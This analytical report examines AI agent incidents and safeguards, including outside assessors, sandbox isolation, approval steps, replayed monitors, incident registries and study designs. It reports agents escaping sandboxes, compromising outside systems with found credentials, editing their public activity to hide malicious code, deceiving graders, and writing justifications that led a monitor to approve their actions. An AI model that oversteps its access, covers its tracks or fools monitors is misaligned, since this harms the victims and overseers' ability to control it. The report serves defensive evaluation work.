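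Critics object that developers are judging their own products while racing against competitors. The developers' frameworks make some allowance for this race. OpenAI's lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI's own safeguards remain more protective than the industry norm, AiNews reports. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra just before a major conference is some evidence against them, although one such decision can't show that OpenAI set its threshold in the right place.

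Outside assessors are the most developed response so far. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

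Apollo's work resembles an attempt to test a safety case from outside. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

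The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

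The restriction on Slack matters for judging a gate because informal messages may show whether staff knew a model had failed its tests and why they went ahead. Outside assessors also lack the authority to act as a gate. They can find faults and embarrass a company that ignores them, but OpenAI's management still decides whether to release the model.

Assessors can't remove the competitive pressure to release, since a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Around the start of December, OpenAI called on leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies wouldn't suffer commercially. It proposed that the first criterion be whether people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. Depending on where the developers set it, that threshold might have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra.

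## Which measures are credited with preventing unauthorised access, and on what evidence

Developers and governments most often recommend monitoring an agent's actions and isolating it from networks to keep it out of systems it has no permission to enter. The evidence for both measures is mainly expert judgement and replays of past incidents. The best controlled comparison instead concerns how clearly the agent's instructions say what it may not do.

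### What ten documents recommend

The table below covers ten documents from 2026. Five come from organisations whose tests reached real systems. These are OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a later assessment in which Anthropic re-examined its incidents and added a fourth, and UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The others are the joint guidance that CISA announced in May, Singapore's framework for agents, the American agencies' October practices, Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of the filings to NIST, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

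A tick means the document recommends the measure, describes its use or says it would have helped. The isolation column includes sandboxes, and the approval column includes broader human review.

| Document | Least privilege | Network isolation | Human approval | Action monitoring | Propensity tests | Red-teaming | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face report | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
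| Anthropic, July incident report | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Anthropic, August security post | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Anthropic, later assessment | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| UK AISI, incident report | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| CISA and partners, joint guidance | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Singapore's framework | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| American agencies' October practices | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Wallsten and Oh Lam, NIST filings | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
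| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card | | | | | ✓ | | |
| Total, at least | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The totals are minimums, because a measure can be missed when a long document mentions it only in passing or under another name. A blank therefore doesn't mean that an organisation ignores or opposes a measure.

A different selection of documents would produce different totals. Anthropic wrote three of the ten, and five concern accidents during tests, which probably favours network isolation over staged access. The documents also aren't independent of one another, since CISA and the NSA worked on both the May guidance and the October practices. Some of the companies that wrote to NIST have a commercial interest in the answer, and Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for a standard.

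Monitoring is the measure mentioned most often, partly because the organisations that had incidents found their own monitoring inadequate. How often a measure is mentioned doesn't prove that it works. After an incident, naming the missing safeguard is much easier than showing that it would have stopped the agent.

The explanation for an incident can also change, which changes the list of measures that might have helped. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Better network isolation addresses the operational failure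 but does not make the models less reckless.

### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege prevents unauthorised access by not giving the agent the means to get in. If the coding agent can't obtain the deployment key, it can't use it to change the live database, whether it is acting on its own initiative, following a hidden instruction or obeying a malicious user.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, filers to NIST most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and rules enforced while the agent runs. The filers didn't accept the model's own refusal as a safeguard, and several companies said that at least one of the rules should operate outside the model, in software that behaves the same way every time. Two policy groups cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences against injection and jailbreaking more than 90% of the time.

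These filings offer expert judgement, but the Hugging Face case allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential that agents had used to take over its package service, and blocked the vulnerable routes. Agents later tried and failed to regain administrator rights over the service, but within two days of the repair they had reached the internet through the same service in another way.

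The restrictions seem to have worked against the problem they covered but done little about the next one. OpenAI made both changes at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much removing the credential contributed. Least privilege also limits only the access an operator controls, and the agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, which they had found online.

Network isolation similarly removes the path between the agent and the system it might enter. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the shared package service. OpenAI therefore now places separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster of machines.

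The case for isolation is stronger in Anthropic's incidents, where the models didn't have to break out because someone had left the internet connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Nobody tested this experimentally, but it is hard to see how a model could have attacked a company on the internet without a connection to it.

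Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources, although models had exploited several configuration errors. That is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many models seriously tried to get out. If few did, the result is only weak evidence of the sandbox's strength.

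The type of isolation matters too. In March 2026, the agent developer Cognition AI told NIST that agents should run in virtual machines instead of containers, which are lighter but share the core of the host's operating system. Four months later, agents at OpenAI gained control of the machine running their containers, and OpenAI moved its riskier work into more strongly isolated virtual machines. This incident supports Cognition's reasoning but doesn't establish how much safer virtual machines are.

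### Human approval

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's permission before taking a risky action. It prevents unauthorised access only if it covers the action and the person understands the request and is willing to refuse. The filings to NIST therefore suggest matching oversight to the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million agreement without a checkpoint.

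The best real example comes from UK AISI's July tests, in which the maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's malicious code despite pressure from identities the agent had invented. In the same episode, a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

Neither person was part of UK AISI's own safeguards. The agent had left the institute's control, and its intended victims stopped it. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The case also provides no success rate for human approval, because one refusal can't show how many reviewers would have approved.

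When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This suggests that a company that asks developers to approve the coding agent's pull requests should show them a record the agent can't alter, as well as the agent's own description of the change.

### OpenAI's replays of the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards around its products, which it had left out of the evaluation, would have made a difference. It reports three main results:

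| Safeguard | How it would stop the agents | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Production harness and system prompt | The model receives instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions | The tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure can fall to less than 1% of the baseline |
| Automated review of actions | A second model checks requests that need elevated permissions, then blocks them or asks the user | The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested |
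| Monitoring of written reasoning and actions | An automated monitor alerts staff, who can stop the run | The current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |

The harness result is the closest of the three to a controlled comparison. OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the production set-up with the short, general prompts it uses for research models. "Less than 1%" means less than 1% of the rate with those prompts. If a model compromised outside infrastructure in 20% of runs with the research prompts, it would do so in fewer than 0.2% with the production set-up.

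OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so another developer can't tell which to copy. The report is inconsistent about the harness, naming the Codex harness in one passage and ChatGPT's in another. Still, a hundredfold reduction is large enough that the effect is probably real, even if the exact figure changes with further testing.

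The automated review could have stopped actions before they happened, but OpenAI doesn't say what share "most" represents or what the unflagged actions would have achieved. A single unflagged action may be enough for an attack to succeed. But blocking one early action might have prevented everything that followed, so the share of flagged actions could also understate the benefit.

An alert a day before the breach would have been early enough to prevent it if staff had then stopped the run. Staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June, so the new 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts may matter as much as the monitor.

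All three results are retrospective and come from OpenAI itself, which describes the first two as preliminary. A developer that already knows how an attack unfolded can adjust its monitors, deliberately or not, to catch that attack, but the next one may look different. A recording also can't show whether a live agent would try something else after being blocked.

### Anthropic's replays and the monitor that believed an excuse

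Anthropic ran similar checks on three of its four incidents. It tested classifiers that block hacking requests, the "auto mode" reviewer that checks actions in its coding product, and a monitor that scans transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Hacking classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed it |
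| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have flagged it, because the model described the harm |

The classifiers did best, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript. They would also have blocked a properly authorised exercise, which is why testers switch them off for hacking evaluations. They can therefore protect a released product, but not the tests in which these incidents happened.

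Auto mode allows the agent to continue after a denial, so Anthropic restarted the models from some of the blocked steps to see what they would do. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and auto mode blocked it again. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that the model might have done the damage anyway.

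The difference between denying 66% and 7% of actions compounds when an attack takes several actions. Suppose an attack needs ten separate actions and the reviewer's decisions are independent. A reviewer that denies 7% of actions would let all ten through about 48% of the time (0.93^10), while one that denies 66% would do so about once in 48,000 attacks (0.34^10). Real decisions aren't independent and agents can try again, so the one-in-48,000 figure is far too optimistic, but a reviewer can still stop a long attack without catching every action.

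The offline monitor's failure is the most worrying result. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

This is a reason to be less confident than OpenAI is in monitoring written reasoning. Reading the reasoning of OpenAI's agents helped because they often wrote explicitly that they were trying to deceive the automated graders, but Mythos 5 wrote a justification instead. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the monitor caught the internal research model only when that model noticed and described the harm it had caused. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate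 whenever either version raises an alarm.

Critics point out that monitors that succeed in replays did not catch the real incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have found them. Anthropic started looking for them two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic concedes that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

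Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 runs, missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A similar attack is now less likely to remain undiscovered, though the larger search too relied on an AI model's judgement.

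The best real example of monitoring comes from UK AISI. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so monitoring shortened the incident but didn't prevent it. The alert came from general security monitoring, and UK AISI thinks a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

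### Tests reveal a fault but do not block it

Permissions and network barriers block actions directly. Propensity tests and red-teaming also appear in lists of safeguards, but they help only if they cover the relevant situation and someone acts on the results.

Anthropic's tests failed at the first of these steps. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

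Anthropic has since built such a test, with a simulated internet and 150 runs per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models, so these rates don't predict how often they would do this in ordinary use. The results still show how much the choice of scenario matters, because the same kind of testing had given no warning before the incidents but exposed the problem easily once the testers knew what to look for.

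Developers should therefore be careful when tests find no failures. In September, OpenAI revised the Astra system card to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Red-teaming has the same limitation. Anthropic had used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, but says this work overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside companies ran.

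A test can also check a safeguard instead of the agent. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape from the sandbox before an evaluation begins. This should happen under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model finds a gap, the partner can close it before running the evaluation hundreds of times. Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for this practice.

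Staged access, the least mentioned measure in the table, limits the damage while users discover problems that the tests missed. None of the five incident documents credits it with stopping an agent, and the support for it here is expert judgement.

### Clearer instructions and different training

The best independent comparison is AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks. Adding one line about scope cut the share of runs in which Astra delivered malicious code from about half to 8%. The model and scenarios stayed the same, so the line very probably caused most of the reduction. However, AISI tested only the ten worst scenarios and simulated all the tools.

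Anthropic now asks evaluators to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim like this can be false. In Anthropic's own incidents, the false claim helped lead the models to conclude that the real systems they had reached were simulated.

How much instructions help depends on the model. When Anthropic added clues to Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Similar clues that the surroundings were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but they only reduce the number of attempts and don't stop those that still occur.

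Training can reduce the number of attempts too. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 in two ways. One version practised more on tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible ones that rewarded only accepting failure. The other became the released Mythos 5. Anthropic then scored both models from 1 (best) to 10 on how readily they reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion. The version with the extra training averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

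Because both versions started from the same point, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between two finished models. But the developer ran the experiment, and the experiment measured reasoning in simulations, not break-ins. Anthropic had left the early tasks of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the model much more usable without them. At the time it suspected that the tasks had made the model lazy, but it now doubts this and regards leaving them out as a mistake.

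### Combining safeguards

Since every measure here has failed or could fail, developers combine several. How much a second safeguard adds depends on which actions it misses:

share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

Suppose a permission check and a monitor each miss 10% of an agent's forbidden actions. If they fail independently, 1% of forbidden actions will get past both (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 out of 1,000 attempts. If they fail on the same actions, the monitor adds nothing and 100 will get through. If the monitor misses half of the actions that the permission check missed, 50 will get through.

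Anthropic's replays of three incidents provide a small real example. Auto mode would not have reliably stopped the internal research model, and the offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5. Each safeguard failed in a different incident, so together they would have detected all three. Independent safeguards that each miss one incident in three would both miss one in nine, but three incidents are far too few to estimate how often these two fail together. The offline monitor also reads transcripts after the event, so it would not necessarily have prevented the incident that auto mode missed.

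Two monitors that rely on the model's reasoning would probably share a weakness, as would two barriers that depend on the same package service. OpenAI now calls for overlapping but independent controls covering prevention, detection and mitigation. A tester can check whether two safeguards are independent by running only the actions that the first one missed through the second.

### The cost in completed work

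Replaying an incident can show what a safeguard would have caught, but testers also have to run the safeguard on ordinary tasks to measure how much legitimate work it would have interrupted.

Even rare false alarms can take up a lot of developers' time. If the coding agent takes 30 actions in each of its 200,000 monthly tasks, a reviewer will check 6 million actions a month. If the reviewer wrongly stops one in 1,000, developers will have to deal with 6,000 interruptions. At two minutes each, these would take 200 hours, and people who approve that many harmless requests may stop reading them carefully.

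A useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with no restrictions, with narrower permissions, and with an approval step. It would count both unauthorised actions and completed tasks. Here is an invented result for 1,000 tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Unauthorised actions | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 900 | 20 | 0 |
| Narrower permissions | 850 | 2 | 0 |
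| Approval step | 880 | 6 | 400 |

Narrower permissions would prevent 18 unauthorised actions, but 50 fewer tasks would be completed, almost three for each action prevented. The approval step would prevent 14 unauthorised actions with 20 fewer tasks completed, but someone would have to make 400 decisions. A company might choose permissions if an unauthorised action could expose customers' data, and approval if most unauthorised actions were easy to reverse. A report that gave only the number of unauthorised actions would omit the lost tasks and the approval decisions.

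*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) reports an independent experiment on a different kind of safeguard, which responds to an incident and is then meant to prevent a repeat. After each step, the agent checks its surroundings against rules written in ordinary language, for example that it must not have copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has broken a rule, it repairs the damage and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

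The researchers tried this with coding agents, agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, and agents that operate a computer. They report that it detected more than 90% of incidents, and that its repairs and its attempts to prevent repeats each succeeded more than 95% of the time. These results are good, but the method acts only after a first incident. That may be acceptable for a misplaced file, which the agent can delete, but not for a secret key that a stranger has already copied. The agent also judges its own conduct, so a model that makes excuses as readily as Mythos 5 might decide that it had broken no rule.

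A false alarm would also leave the user with an unfinished job, because the method ends the original task once the agent has repaired the damage.

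## Checking after release whether incidents became rarer

If assessments and safeguards work, users of the released agent should see fewer incidents. A company can check this only if it kept comparable incident records before and after it introduced these measures.

### What to record

For the coding agent, the company would need to record:

- incidents and near misses, under definitions that stay the same
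- the number of tasks the agent completed
- the agent's permissions in each task
- the version of the model, prompt and harness in use
- how the company learned of each incident.

If a company starts counting blocked attempts as incidents in June, June will look worse even if the agent behaves as before. Logging every forbidden action and the run it belonged to would let someone recount old events under a new definition.

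If an agent has 10 incidents in 1 million tasks one year and 20 in 5 million the next, its incident count doubles but its rate falls from 10 to 4 per million tasks. If the true rate hadn't changed, a fall at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

A fall in the incident rate could still be misleading if the agent's permissions changed. Suppose the agent causes 18 incidents per million tasks when it can edit files and 2 per million when it can only read them. If half of the first year's tasks allowed editing, the overall rate would be 10 per million. If only one in eight did the next year, the rate would be 4 per million. The rate would have fallen only because more of the tasks were read-only, and the agent would be no safer at either kind.

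### What incident collections can show

Outsiders rarely have such records, so they rely on collections of publicly reported incidents. The most detailed one for agents is *The Agent Incident Registry*, which Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) published in September. They searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

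The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of these (24%). In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. Most of the other records show only that harm was possible. For example, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

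The 24% figure does not measure how often agent failures cause harm, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of their counts as rates. The registry contains only what people disclosed, and security researchers often publish flaws that nobody has exploited. In the full catalogue, only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from real attacks and accidents. The 24% therefore depends heavily on how much researchers publish. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40%.

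The registry provides only weak evidence that human approval reduces harm. Harm occurred in 54% of the main group's records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about agents that needed approval, but the approval group has just 25 records, and 23 of them are disclosures or demonstrations. When the researchers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the figures were 45% and 41%. Companies also seldom report an attack that a safeguard stopped, so the registry can't show which safeguards work.

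The catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in tests. In full, it has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. InjecAgent, a hijacking benchmark from 2024, has 1,054 test cases, all involving an attacker. A developer that used only this benchmark would have had no test for the Replit failure. Some of the 92 failures involve physical systems such as robots, but the gap also exists for generative agents. In the main group, 34 of the 81 harmful records (42%) had no attacker. Propensity tests cover part of this gap.

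Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since they chose what to collect and how to label it, and their employer sells security products for agents and may benefit if agents look dangerous. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's decisions, so the check wasn't independent. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly warn about their own numbers, and these warnings are more credible because they go against their employer's interest.

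### Broader databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of "harms or near harms" from all kinds of AI. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 entries added between May and July 2026, after counting 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. The increase is weak evidence about agents, because only 11 of the 148 entries are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

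The increase may not reflect a rise in incidents. Atherton explains that some clusters result from what he chose to research. After seeing reports of AI-generated election videos in Kosovo, he worked backwards through the local press and added many older cases. Entries also differ greatly in size. The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant is a single entry, although it affected about 20,000 accounts. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out that past totals also change because the database keeps adding incidents from earlier years.

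The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It uses software to find and label news stories, and its definition of a hazard is very broad. The entries for 2 December include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes.

The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share measures incidents against news coverage rather than use, so a surge of articles about AI companies' profits would lower it even if agents were no safer.

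Reports about a single system would be more informative. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people affected by a system should be able to report problems to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. Something like this happened informally in April 2025, when complaints on social media led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update after about a week. But that problem was widespread and easy to show in a post, whereas a failure that affects only a few people may never attract attention.

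A reporting scheme for agents would also have to accept reports from people affected by someone else's agent, such as the gym customer whom Andrew's agent removed from a waiting list. That customer might not know that an agent was responsible. To calculate an incident rate, the organisation running the scheme would still need the agent's operator to report how many tasks the agent had performed.

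### One agent followed through an evaluation programme

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examined a single agent much more closely. The agent, Zara, conducts tens of thousands of live video job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, checking nine aspects of each interview, such as its structure, the agent's delays and whether the sound matched the picture.

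Reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations, but the average score hardly changed because a stricter reviewer had joined in May. Both reviewers had scored parts of nine batches, and on those batches the new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's. The researchers estimated the rise in reliability after removing this difference.

The researchers estimate that serious failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in May, after a large update, and fell to 2.5% in August. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recordings rather than the interviews. A company that looked only at the average score would have missed the rise in serious failures.

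When a company replaces an automated monitor, the number of recorded incidents can rise even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed, because the new monitor may be stricter. The company should run both monitors on the same tasks for a while before comparing incident counts from before and after the switch.

Zara's reliability also sometimes changed when the firm had logged no new release. Possible reasons include changes to settings kept outside the main code, a supplier changing a model without renaming it, and a different mix of candidates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, but it suggests that a version number alone doesn't fully record what was running.

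Support tickets provided a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, the number of tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews doubled. The number of these tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, and their number relative to tickets about technical issues fell by about 10% a month. This makes it more likely that the improvement was real, although many candidates who have a bad interview never complain.

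Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement. The firm evaluated the agent throughout, so they had no unevaluated agent to compare it with. No entry in the code history cites an evaluation finding. About 63% of the groups of code changes came within a week of reviewers signing off scores, but about 67% would have done so by chance. Engineers may have learned of the problems in other ways and fixed them anyway.

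One episode looks like a successful deployment gate. The reviewers also scored versions the firm was testing before release, and in May and June their overall rating of these versions fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. The fault never reached the live product, but nobody recorded whether engineers held it back because of the ratings or their own tests. The detailed checklist scores barely changed, so a gate that relied on the checklist alone would probably have let the faulty version through.

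The firm can still decide whether to continue the programme. Its reviewers cost about $7,800 a month, and in September it received about 430 fewer interview tickets than it would have if they had grown in line with technical tickets. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that difference. This estimate depends on the starting month of the comparison and leaves out the cost of the engineers' time.

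This is the closest study to the one assessors need, but it follows one agent and mostly evaluates it after release. No published study appears to compare incident rates between agents that received more assessment before release and agents that received less.

### A comparison from medicine

AI-enabled medical devices are better documented, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the devices it authorises, evidence summaries and recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%.

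Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. We would expect this difference if testing before sale prevents failures. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that some of the faults might have been detectable beforehand.

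A later study makes the case for pre-release testing look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they also found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone.

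After accounting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The risk without a study was now about a third higher, down from three times as high before the adjustment, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Part of this drop may be due to the statistical method, which deliberately shrinks weak associations towards zero.

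Devices with missing study information had an estimated risk of recall at any given time that was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The uncertainty range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still treat this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability, which is less than researchers usually require.

Neither study can show that validation prevented recalls, because a manufacturer that pays for a clinical study may also design its products more carefully. Both studies relied on what companies had reported publicly, so they may have misclassified devices with unpublished tests as unvalidated.

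Recalls are also a poor substitute for an incident rate because they are responses to problems, and a careful manufacturer may recall a device sooner than a careless one. Neither study divided recalls by the number of patients or scans. In Lee and colleagues' study, public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be responsible, but wider use of these companies' devices could also explain some of the difference.

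Medical devices usually have a narrow purpose, whereas an agent can use many tools and may change every few weeks. Developers often fix agents through software updates, but Lee and colleagues counted a device's software update only if the manufacturer labelled it a recall. The medical evidence makes it somewhat more plausible that assessment helps, but it is a poor guide to how much assessment would help with agents.

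### Why assessed agents may look worse

Companies are likely to test their riskiest agents most. Suppose a payments agent would cause 40 incidents per million tasks without an assessment, and the assessment halves this to 20. A calendar agent that nobody assesses causes 5. A simple comparison would make the assessed agent look four times as dangerous, even though the assessment prevented half of its incidents. (These figures and the others in this part are invented.)

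Medical devices show a similar pattern. The FDA doesn't let outside reviewers handle some higher-risk devices. Ren and colleagues estimate that these devices had 1.67 times the recall risk of devices eligible for outside review, although the uncertainty range again included no difference. They suggest the ineligible devices may simply have been riskier to begin with.

Better monitoring can also make a programme that reduced incidents appear to have increased them. If a company cuts its true rate from 10 incidents per million tasks to 5, but the share it detects rises from 30% to 90%, the recorded rate will rise from 3 to 4.5. This is likely because companies that introduce a gate often improve their monitoring at the same time.

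Changes in use and capability can raise or lower the incident rate. A newer model may make fewer mistakes even if nobody assessed it, but harder work and wider permissions may lead to more. A before-and-after comparison would include these effects in its estimate of the assessment's effect.

Timing creates another bias, since companies often tighten their procedures after a bad month. If the agent averages six incidents a month and the company introduces a gate after a month with 12, the next month will probably have fewer incidents even if the gate does nothing.

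### A study that could separate the causes

A fairer test would introduce the gate at different times in different companies. Suppose 24 companies each use their own coding agent, and researchers draw lots to decide when each company adopts the gate. Four companies start every two months until all have it. In any month, researchers can compare companies that have the gate with those still waiting. A new model or a new kind of attack would affect both groups, and drawing lots would prevent the most worried companies from all going first.

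Zhang and Esposito explain that introducing evaluation at different times for different groups of users works only if each group has a separate agent, because a repair to a shared agent would reach every group.

Every company would need the same monitoring and incident definitions several months before the first company introduced the gate, so that detection didn't improve along with assessment. The people who classify incidents shouldn't know which companies have the gate. Companies would also record which test finding led to each change, so the researchers could see whether any benefit came from repairs, tighter permissions or withheld agents. Companies waiting for the gate could keep their usual safeguards, so the study wouldn't require anyone to remove protection.

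A risk assessment that can block release can also lower the incident rate by keeping agents out of use. The researchers should therefore keep every company in the comparison, even if its agent is blocked, and report how much work each company completed.

The study would have to be large because incidents are rare. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

tasks per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (2 × (√r₁ − √r₂)²)

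r₁ and r₂ are the incident rates per task without and with the gate. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, which limits false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 incidents per million tasks takes roughly 4.6 million tasks per group, with about 46 incidents expected without the gate and 23 with it.

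| Fall in incidents per million tasks | Tasks needed per group | Time for one company with 200,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | 460,000 | 2.3 months |
| 10 to 5 | 4.6 million | 23 months |
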